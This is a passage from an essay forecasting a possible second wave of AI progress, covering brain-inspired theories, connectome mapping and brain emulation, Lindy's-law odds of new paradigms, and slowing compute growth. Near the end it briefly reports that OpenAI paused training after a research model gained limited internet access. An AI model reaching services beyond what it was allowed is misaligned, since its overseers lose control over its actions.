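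In AI terms, this is reinforcement learning with a world model, and the steering part provides the reward. The hard question is which algorithm the learning part uses. Byrnes thinks it must be fairly simple, because the cortex repeats much the same structure about 100 million times and the genome is too small to hold a complicated design. The same brain that evolved on the African savannah can also farm, do science and build rockets.

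Byrnes also says that a correct and complete theory of the cortex would let somebody write a program that could see, talk, do science and run a company. He says that dozens of theories try to explain what the cortex's six or so layers do, but that they disagree with each other and have produced only toy simulations. His own theory does not meet this standard either, because it does not specify the learning algorithm. He hopes that nobody works out the algorithm soon, since he expects the resulting machines to be dangerous.

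How much modest results count against brain-inspired theories depends on how the brain's algorithm is put together. Evolution works in small steps that usually each have to be useful, so the algorithm should contain many parts that are useful on their own. A half-right theory should then beat current methods at something important. None of the systems above has done so at scale. Byrnes answers that AI researchers already use the parts that work alone, and that the missing piece is the cortex's learning algorithm. A half-right theory of that algorithm may show little, just as a copy of a steam engine may not move until its last part is in place.

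If Byrnes is right, we can't tell from the weak results so far whether the theory is near or far away, and nobody could predict when it will arrive. Yet the second-wave forecast depends on it arriving at roughly the right time.

### What neuroscience has given AI

Neuroscience has most clearly influenced AI in vision. In the 1960s Hubel and Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular positions and angles, and others that respond to an edge anywhere within a wider area. Convolutional networks, the image networks behind the boom of 2012, have a similar structure. They detect the same small pattern anywhere in a picture, and later layers combine the results. But *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* points out that these networks draw as much on signal processing and calculus-based training methods as on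 neuroscience.

Reinforcement learning is more disputed, and the most striking exchange ran from AI to neuroscience. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, a program learns from changes in its own expectations. Its error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward it has just received, V(s) is the future reward it expected a moment ago, V(s′) is what it expects now, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a monkey gets juice worth 1 shortly after a light comes on, and ignore γ. At first the juice is a surprise, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, δ is 1 when the light comes on and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice then fails to come, δ is −1.

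Neurons that release the chemical dopamine behave in much the same way. At first they fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Later they fire at the light that predicts it instead, and they fall briefly silent when expected juice does not arrive. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained these recordings with the equation from computer science that AI researchers already had. Their explanation remains one of the best examples of a precise theory of something the brain does.

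*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) gives a different history, in which studies of animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. Both accounts are partly right. Psychologists had described how animals learn from reward long before Sutton, and AI researchers drew on those descriptions but took very little from the study of neurons. The mathematics came mostly from control theory.

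The transformer drew even less on neuroscience. Zador and colleagues mention a loose inspiration from attention in the brain, while *Counterfactual Reasoning* finds no derivation from brain circuits. The design came from machine translation, where engineers wanted a model that could relate each word to every other word and run efficiently on available chips. The most important AI design of the past decade therefore needed hardly any neuroscience, which is a bad sign for the forecast's third condition.

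### The NeuroAI manifesto and the bitter lesson

Zador and his 26 co-authors, who include LeCun, Hawkins and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, think the lack of recent exchange is a missed opportunity. They argue that neuroscientists have learned an enormous amount in the past few decades, while AI researchers still draw on much older findings. They want governments to train researchers in both fields, pay for a shared computing platform on the scale of a particle accelerator, and support basic research on how brains compute.

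They also propose a goal, the "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. A robotic or simulated beaver would have to build a dam, and a squirrel to jump through trees. They chose animals because, like Moravec, they see physical skill as the older and larger part of intelligence. On this view, the step from a mouse to a human should be small compared with the step from nothing to a mouse.

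Events since 2023 have not followed that order. AI models became strong at mathematics before any robot could match a mouse, so machines evidently do not need an animal's physical skills first. The second half of the argument has held up better, because the abilities that animals share are still among the hardest for present methods, and they are the ones a general work bot needs most.

Energy is another reason to study brains. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to the manifesto. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so that much energy could power one for about 5,700 years. The comparison overstates the brain's advantage a little, because a company can train a model once and then run many copies, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

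A familiar objection to brain-inspired AI is that engineers did not need to copy birds to build aeroplanes. Zador and colleagues reply that aviation pioneers did study birds, and that AI researchers want human-level intelligence, whereas aircraft designers don't want bird-level flight. Engineers who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would have good reason to study how birds do it. This argument supports studying brains, but it doesn't show that doing so is the quickest way to human-level AI. Engineers might also train the machine to land on a branch through millions of simulated landings.

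Sutton gave the best-known argument for the quicker way in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. Chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of moves, which disappointed researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge usually helped at first, then held the program back. Sutton recommended search and learning because both keep improving with more computing power.

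Sutton's warning against built-in knowledge applies most strongly to AXIOM, which has objects and simple motions built in. The warning is not an argument against a general learning algorithm based on the brain.

The extra compute that predictive coding needs does not rule it out. Training compute is growing about fourfold a year, so a method that needs twelve times as much would be less than two years behind. Developers would accept that delay for a network that could learn on the job for years without losing old skills, but researchers have not yet shown that predictive coding can do this at scale.

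Investors have backed LeCun's AMI Labs, whose approach borrows least from neuroscience. ARIA, a British government research agency, helped pay for the ImageNet experiment through its Scaling Compute programme, which suggests that it is more interested in cheaper computing than in a theory of the mind. The clearest example in the manifesto of public funding for research on the brain itself came from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, which paid for a detailed map of part of a mouse's cortex in order to find new AI algorithms in it.

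## How far brain maps and brain emulation have come

IARPA hoped to use brain maps to find new algorithms. The maps could also be used for brain emulation, which means running a brain's mapped structure as a computer simulation that behaves as the brain did. Researchers would not need to know why the wiring works, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read.

An emulation therefore has to reproduce what happens inside a brain as well as its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

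For the second-wave forecast, brain maps could help researchers find the missing theory. A working emulation of a human brain could also produce a general work bot without any theory, and the forecast's third condition would then fail.

### How researchers map a brain

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. They need this detail because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Software then aligns the pictures and traces each neuron from slice to slice. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices of 20 nanometres, so if the software made one mistake per 10,000 slices, it would make five on that fibre. These mistakes can break a neuron into pieces or join two separate neurons. People find and correct them by hand. This step,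 called proofreading, has cost more than all the others.

The finished map shows which neurons connect and how many synapses, or contact points, join them. It shows little about the molecules at those synapses, so modellers have to estimate how strong each connection is, and often whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Many maps also miss gap junctions, direct electrical links about 2 nanometres wide, and none shows the chemical signals that spread between neurons outside the synapses.

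The map records a single moment, so it also leaves out the rules by which connections change with experience. This is a serious gap for AI because those rules are a large part of the learning algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing. A map could rule out some candidate algorithms but would not directly reveal the right one.

The largest maps at the level of synapses are:

| Animal | Neurons in the whole animal or brain | What researchers have mapped | Year |
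|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, combined from several worms | 1986 |
| Fruit fly, female | 140,000 | Whole brain | 2024 |
| Fruit fly, male | 166,700 | Brain and nerve cord | 2026 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex with about 120,000 neurons, some 2% of them proofread | 2025 |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of cortex with about 16,000 neurons, 104 of them proofread | 2024 |

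Mapping the worm's neurons took 15 years because John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues had to trace them on printed photographs with coloured pens. Mapping the female fly's brain required 33 person-years of proofreading. According to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), the male fly's map is the first to cover every connection in the brain and nerve cord of an adult male animal. The map shows how the brain's commands reach the body. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the male fly project took ten years and required 44 person-years of proofreading.

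### What the fly's wiring can predict

The best test of how much wiring alone explains is a simulation of the female fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, treat each neuron as something like a leaky bucket. Its voltage rises when other neurons excite it and gradually leaks away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and pushes the voltage of the neurons it connects to up or down. The size of each push is

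W × n × s

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, s is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits, and W is the strength of one synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. If a neuron receives signals through 40 excitatory and 25 inhibitory synapses at the same moment, the net push is 15W.

The researchers fitted only W to data. They made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second and set W so that a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which neurons respond to other tastes or to a touch on the antenna, and the effects of silencing or activating particular neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct.

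That is an impressive score for a model with one fitted number. But the predictions mostly concern feeding and grooming, which neuroscientists already understood well, and the value of W also came from feeding. The simulated neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas many real ones fire all the time. The model has no gap junctions and cannot learn. It treats dopamine, which carries the learning signal described in the previous section, as simple excitation.

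In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports "91% behavior accuracy", but this looks like an earlier model's score for predictions about neurons, not a measure of the new fly's behavior. The simulated fly cannot form memories. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Philip Shiu, who led the earlier model and co-wrote the emulation report, owns shares in Eon.

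The male fly's map inspired many more demonstrations in September. Within two days of its publication in the journal *Cell*, a graduate student had used GPT-6 Astra to put a fly controlled by the map into the game Minecraft. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained too heavily on one track and hardly used what it saw.

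Engineers who only want fly-like movement can get more of it from current methods. Zanichelli and colleagues describe another project in which an ordinary neural network learned to control a detailed simulated fly body through imitation and reinforcement learning, without a wiring map. The simulated fly could walk, fly and make sharp turns.

A map may be more useful for finding principles when researchers combine it with this kind of training. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons from partial maps of the fly's visual system. They kept the mapped connections and trained the unknown strengths until the network could detect motion in film clips. Its neurons came to prefer the same directions of motion as the real ones. The training supplied details that the map leaves out, but neuroscientists already knew the computation that the network recovered.

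### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for 40 years, and it has only 302 neurons, yet no simulation reproduces its full range of behaviour. One of the best simulations, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the neurons and can make a simulated worm's body zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Real worms also learn, sleep, search for food and avoid places where they have come to harm.

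Part of the problem is that signals also travel outside the mapped connections. When researchers activated individual neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often took different routes from those the anatomy suggested. Worms have more than 300 neuropeptides, chemicals that can influence neurons some distance away, and no simulation of the worm includes them. Up to half of the mapped connections also differ between worms of the same age and sex.

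Recordings of living worms could fill some of these gaps, but the best ones cover only about half the neurons. Schons (2026) explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width each second, too fast for software to follow every neuron. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. The results suggest that predicting 180 steps ahead would take about 30 times as much data.

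Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm, but Schons replies that small animals can be harder to record than large ones. The worm project has also had little money, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Even so, the worm shows that a complete map can be available for decades without leading to an emulation or to a theory that AI researchers can use.

Zebrafish larvae may provide a better test. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours, then sliced and photographed the same brain to compare its wiring with its activity. They expected to finish the map in 2026.

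### From a fly to a mouse, and from a mouse to a person

A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The step from worm to fly was similar in size to the one from fly to mouse, at about 460 times, and took 38 years. Costs have fallen a great deal over that time, from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to around $100 in recent projects on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the cost of a complete map:

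| Cost per neuron | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| 1 cent | $700,000 | $860 million |

The $100 figure does not apply directly to mice. Proofreading takes about 20 minutes for a fly neuron but 40 hours for a large mouse cortical neuron, whose branches are far longer and more complex. But about three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small.

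Computing power is less of an obstacle. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits the male fly's 166,700 neurons on a single chip. Schons estimates that a simple simulation would need about 20 high-end AI chips for a mouse and 20,000 for a person, a number that large data centres already have. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. But they estimated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual neurons, and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. Their simulation shows that a computer can hold a network of that size, but it is little evidence of whether the network would behave like a brain.

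### How AI changes the cost

AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper by speeding up proofreading, which was the most expensive step. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion, and that the project could take 17 years. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, a system trained to recognize what real neurons look like and reject implausible joins. It reportedly makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images.

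If that speed held for the whole mouse brain and costs fell in proportion, proofreading would cost about $83–250 million instead of $7–21 billion. The total would be roughly $280–550 million, and photographing the slices would become the largest expense or close to it. Schons thinks newer methods could produce a map in about five years for $100 million, but elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions, which fits the Wellcome estimate better.

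Mapping a mouse brain could still take a great deal of human work. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would need about 3,300 person-years, 100 times as much as the female fly's brain.

Other advances could supply some of the missing information. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells until ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. They can then stain particular molecules to see which chemicals a neuron uses. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives neurons different combinations of proteins as barcodes, so that software can recognise the same neuron on both sides of a damaged slice. In its test on mouse tissue, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

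AI is also speeding up the modelling. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) used Claude models to write parts of its code.

Recording living brains is harder to speed up, because tissue scatters light. Microscopes can record up to a million neurons near the surface of a mouse's brain, or about 1.4% of the total, but only about twice a second at that scale. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of a mouse's neurons at a useful speed. A mouse emulation would therefore depend on working out how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody has yet done reliably even for a worm.

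### Whether an emulation could arrive by the 2050s

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years, or by about 2034. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same range, but it draws on the same study, so it adds little independent support. If the small emulations succeed, Schons's optimistic estimate is that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that either could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse emulation could take 10 years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. The late end of his range is therefore around 2049 for a mouse and close to 2100 for a human.

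His budget for emulating a person also looks too low. Elsewhere in the essay he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole emulation.

The evidence therefore supports a complete map of the mouse brain before the 2050s, if someone pays for it. A mouse emulation by then is possible but depends on an unproven method for predicting neural activity from brain structure. A human emulation by 2059 would need nearly everything to go right. An accurate fly emulation by 2034 that learns and copes with situations its makers did not test would be good reason to take the later dates more seriously.

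A human emulation might still make a poor work bot. Schons expects the first ones to combine data from many brains and to lack any one person's memories, so they would presumably have to learn a job from the beginning. They would also be expensive to run. If each of the 20,000 chips cost $1 an hour, one emulated worker would cost $20,000 an hour. If that price halved every two and a half years, it would reach $20 in about 2051. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work.

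Mouse brain maps could be useful sooner. If one is ready in the late 2030s, researchers could use it to test theories of the cortex at about the time the second-wave forecast requires such a theory. They would still have to work out the learning rules from other experiments.

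## How long a new approach takes to arrive and mature

A map of a mouse's brain might help someone find a new theory in the late 2030s, but so might many other things, and nobody can predict when a discovery will happen. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander still tries to estimate the odds of a new paradigm arriving, to show that needing one doesn't necessarily mean a long wait.

Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree and asks where the branch leading to AGI splits from the branch leading to today's chatbots. He dates the multilayer perceptron, a neural network with a layer of units between input and output, to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the transformer. Someone who thinks deep learning itself was a wrong turn is waiting for a discovery as big as deep learning, which arrived 16 years ago.

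### The rule behind the estimate

Alexander turns these dates into odds using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. In his companion post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he gives the example that a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, while one that last erupted ten minutes ago probably will.

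If an approach has lasted t years, the chance that no successor comes within x more years is

t / (t + x)

When x equals t, the chance of a successor is one half, so the median wait is as long as the time that has already passed. The chance reaches 25% when x is a third of t, which is three years for the transformer and just over five for deep learning. Alexander points out that people who believe in language models expect AGI about that soon.

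The end of 2040 is 14 years from now, and the end of 2059 is 33. The rule gives these chances:

| Approach to replace | Age in 2026 | No successor by end of 2040 | First successor in 2041–2059 | No successor by end of 2059 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 years | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 53% | 21% | 33% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 59 years | 81% | 17% | 64% |

The choice of ancestor greatly changes the chances that a successor comes before 2040 or after 2059, but the chance that it comes in between stays at about one in five. Alexander's list also includes the step-by-step reasoning that models learned in 2024. If that counts as a new approach, t is 2, and the chance of no successor by the end of 2040 falls to 12.5%.

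### What the rule assumes

The formula follows from a simple model of ignorance, which Ord (2023) traces to Pierre-Simon Laplace in *The Lindy Effect*. Suppose a discovery has the same unknown chance k of arriving in any year, and every value of k from zero to some maximum K is equally likely. Averaged over these values, the chance of waiting T years without the discovery is about 1/(KT) when T is large. Dividing the chance for t + x years by the chance for t years cancels K and leaves t/(t + x).

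Each year without a successor to the transformer is further evidence that k is small, even if the transformer does not become harder to replace as it ages. But Ord shows that the pattern disappears if the yearly chance grows exponentially, and the number of AI researchers has been growing very fast. Alexander also expects new ideas to become harder to find, and says that in most fields this roughly cancels the effect of having more researchers. He thinks the growth in researchers will have the larger effect in AI, so he treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait.

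Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the rule is suitable only when nothing is known about how long such things usually take. One of his examples is the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917. In 1996 the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If they were as likely to win each year as any other major-league team, the chance was 26%. Their win in 2005 proves little by itself, but the second estimate used relevant information that the rule ignores.

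The rule also does badly just after an advance. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the rule gave an 89% chance of a successor by 2026. Tom Davidson, who wrote about such methods for Open Philanthropy in 2021, discusses a similar problem in a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Counted from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, Laplace's method would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and more than 90% within a decade, which Davidson thinks was far too high. He found that even in a list of quick and dramatic technical advances, reaching a milestone took more than 50 years on average, and the list left out failed projects.

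The table above applies if AGI needs only one discovery. If it needs several, each as large as the transformer and dependent on the one before, the same model gives the chance of finding n of them within x years as (x/(t + x)) to the power n. For the transformer, the chance of having them all by the end of 2040 is 61% for one discovery, 37% for two and 23% for three. The chance that the last one arrives between 2041 and 2059 rises from 18% to 25% and then 26%, so under this rule too, needing several discoveries makes a second wave more likely.

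### From the idea to wide use

Researchers also need time to turn an idea into a useful machine. Backpropagation took 26 years to get from its 1986 demonstration to the deep-learning boom of 2012, or 42 years counting from 1970, when the mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of the method. The transformer led to ChatGPT in only five years.

The next table uses Alexander's rule to estimate the chance that AI built on a successor first arrives between 2041 and 2059, assuming that general-purpose AI arrives a fixed number of years after the idea behind it.

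| Approach to replace | No lag | 5-year lag | 26-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 18% | 26% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 21% | 28% | 30% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 17% | 19% | 11% |

If the lag is 26 years, the idea has to arrive by 2033. That is quite likely for a successor to the transformer and unlikely for something as basic as the multilayer perceptron. The best case for a second wave is therefore an idea that arrives soon and takes decades to develop.

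The shorter lag seems the better guide. Backpropagation had to wait for much faster computers and large sets of labelled images. Alexander says that most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, and that AI companies could now quickly give a promising new idea enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

A five-year timeline assumes that the idea suits the hardware companies already own. Predictive coding, for example, trains networks far more slowly on that hardware than backpropagation does. A theory that needed new chips, or needed robots to learn slowly in the real world, could take much longer.

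The successor to today's approach may also exist already. Nobody in 1986 could have known that backpropagation would one day be used to train the leading AI models, and an obscure paper from 2015 could prove similarly important. In that case, some of the lag between invention and maturity has already passed.

### Byrnes's 30 person-years

Steven Byrnes expects the last stage to be much shorter than either precedent. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that once a brain-like approach shows any apparent progress towards AGI, researchers will need 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this to take at most two years. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario involves millions of person-years of work over the same range of abilities.

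Byrnes bases the estimate on his view that intelligence has a fairly simple core. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, so they become useful early but then have no obvious way to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like learner would have to work out everything for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. Byrnes thinks an algorithm that could reach human understanding this way would need little extra work to surpass it. Most of the difficult research would therefore happen before anyone outside the field noticed.

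Byrnes also points to about 100,000 neuroscience papers that describe the brain in great detail. AI researchers can't make much use of them now, because nobody knows how the details fit together. He expects that once someone understands the outline, engineers who get stuck will be able to look up how the brain solves the problem.

Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years leaves out the search for the theory, which could take far longer. In 2025 he estimated that superintelligence was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which means it would arrive between roughly 2030 and 2050. If every year in that range is equally likely, the chance that it arrives after 2040 is about one half. He also expects such an AI to learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, as a person can. If so, a theory found in 2050 could still lead to general work bots by 2059.

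A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the change will be slower and more visible. Developers would probably start with an inefficient version of the new approach, which might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, then combine it with language models and improve it over time. The commenter adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet turning that core into today's models took many years. Even Go and chess programs took years to pass through the range of human skill.

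LeCun's own estimate is another reason to doubt that the last stage will be so short. He published a detailed plan for human-level AI in 2022, and in 2024 he said carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more. Byrnes could answer that LeCun's plan is still in its obscure stage, which Byrnes's two-year estimate does not cover. But this makes Byrnes's estimate hard to test in advance, because an approach can count against it only after producing something impressive.

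The reply's account seems more likely, because researchers already mix new ideas with old methods whenever that brings results sooner. V-JEPA 2, for example, combines LeCun's prediction method with a standard transformer. Still, the second-wave forecast depends less on whether the approach takes two years or ten to mature than on when the theory arrives, which could vary by decades.

### Why computing power will grow more slowly

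Present methods have improved largely because developers keep using more computing power, but growth in that computing power will probably slow around 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total has been tripling each year, and leading companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of it. If the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total keeps tripling, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow little faster than the world total.

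For that total to grow fourfold a year, companies would have to more than double their spending every year, even with chips improving. Spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034, more than the whole world economy produces today. Epoch AI therefore thinks growth at this rate can continue only if AI transforms the economy first.

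Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Companies can buy chips in about half a year, but a data centre takes one to two years and a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five. Investors want to see some return before they pay for the next expansion, so longer projects delay it. A simple extrapolation of the trend would have a company owning a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but the longer lead times would push that to around 2035.

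Electricity may run short before chips do. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Longer training accounts for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. But Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months is not worthwhile, and expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027.

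The slowdown has not started yet. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is still doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. People have also announced the end of such trends too early. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes a team at the Wharton business school that fitted curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted that growth would level off, but the next model did much better than they had predicted.

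Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a consensus forecast in which the largest cloud companies' spending rises from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030, or 19% a year. If chips also give 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the computing power these companies add annually would grow by about 55% a year, close to the 50% that 80,000 Hours expects from 2029. Slowing from quadrupling each year to 50% growth would cut the pace by a factor of about 3.4, from two doublings a year to 0.58. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar figure and concludes that matching the scaling of the roughly six years since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years.

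What this does to AI's abilities depends on how closely they follow computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that both computing power and time horizons had grown at steady exponential rates. They assume that new algorithms come mainly from experiments, which also need computing power, and derive the rule

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

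where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, so do time horizons. The researchers found a roughly straight-line relationship in two families of models trained with different amounts of computing power, though it levelled off somewhat at the top.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending plans. Compared with the simple trend, a 50% success rate on month-long tasks would be delayed from 2029 to 2033, and an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Higher levels of ability are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. These dates are probably too late, since time horizons have recently doubled much faster than every seven months. The researchers also assume that AI cannot greatly speed up its own development while chips are scarce, which Erdil and Greenblatt dispute.

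### Whether timelines should have two humps

Many people's timelines have a peak in the yearly chance of AGI before about 2030, because AGI seems most likely while computing power is growing fastest. The second-wave view adds another peak in the 2040s or 2050s. A slowdown in computing power only lowers the yearly chance and leaves a long tail of later dates, so it does not create the second peak.

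Under Alexander's rule, the chance that a successor to the transformer arrives is 10% in 2027, 1.6% in 2041 and 0.9% in 2050. A five-year lag moves the most likely year for AI based on the new idea to 2032, still well before 2040.

The result changes somewhat if discoveries depend on computing power instead of time. Davidson's work for Open Philanthropy lets each trial be either a calendar year or a doubling of computing power. Growing fourfold a year, training compute has doubled about 18 times since 2017. If it keeps that pace until the end of 2030 and then grows by 50% a year, it will double almost 14 more times by the end of 2040 and another 11 times by the end of 2059. Using doublings instead of years raises the chance of no successor by 2040 from 39% to 57% and lowers the chance that one first arrives between 2041 and 2059 from 18% to 15%, so the probability shifts mainly to dates after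 2059.

A second hump requires a reason for the yearly chance to rise again. Alexander suggests that it could rise because AI companies have little incentive to risk money on new approaches while the old one is still improving. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried researchers' existing proposals, and then renewed progress. That would put the second hump soon after the first, perhaps in the mid-2030s. A hump in the 2050s requires something slower, such as several discoveries that have to come in order, or a theory that depends on brain maps nobody will have until the late 2030s.

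### Markets and laws

Investors could make the slowdown come sooner. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Three weeks later, 环球网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026), a Chinese news report, reported banks' forecasts for AI spending. JPMorgan expects it to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, but quarterly growth to fall almost to zero by early 2028. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects AI investment to fall by about 10% in 2028.

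A fall of that size would not be another AI winter. If companies spent 10% less on chips that gave 30% more computing power per dollar, they would still add 17% more computing power than they added the year before. Demand is also strong. Companies that rent out chips have customers lined up for years, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026). A deeper slump could also hurt the search for a new theory, because LeCun's company and others like it depend on investors.

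Governments could cause a longer interruption. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development in the US, as Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. Companies' own pauses have been short. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. An enforced ten-year ban would change a forecast for the 2050s, but pauses of a few weeks do not.

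Such a ban would probably delay present methods more than brain-inspired research. Governments can find and inspect giant data centres, but Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could learn everything from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. He estimates that tens of thousands of people or groups could train such an AI once the method was known, and he doubts that any government could stop researchers from publishing small experiments. If he is right, a long pause could produce something very like a second wave, with no AGI before 2040 and then a breakthrough based on a new theory, even though present methods might have succeeded without the ban.

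### AI systems that look for the theory

AI could also shorten the wait by finding the theory. Byrnes doubted this in 2025, expecting language models to help about as much as earlier research tools such as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He argued that an important idea can escape everyone despite huge rewards, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproven despite a million-dollar prize but was proved by Alpöge and Claude in 2026.

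Byrnes's argument is weaker without that example, and his view that one graphics card is enough to train a brain-like AI weakens it further. If he is right, a company could have AI agents write and test thousands of candidate learning algorithms at little cost. Erdil's point about scarce chips would apply only if the best algorithms needed enormous scale to show their advantage.

The search could still be much harder than finding a proof, because nobody has a tool that checks part of a learning algorithm the way Lean checks part of a proof. If a half-right theory of the cortex achieves almost nothing, as Byrnes suspects, the agents would have no way to tell a nearly correct idea from a useless one. The models in Epoch AI's research tasks also reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts, which the agents would have to stop doing.

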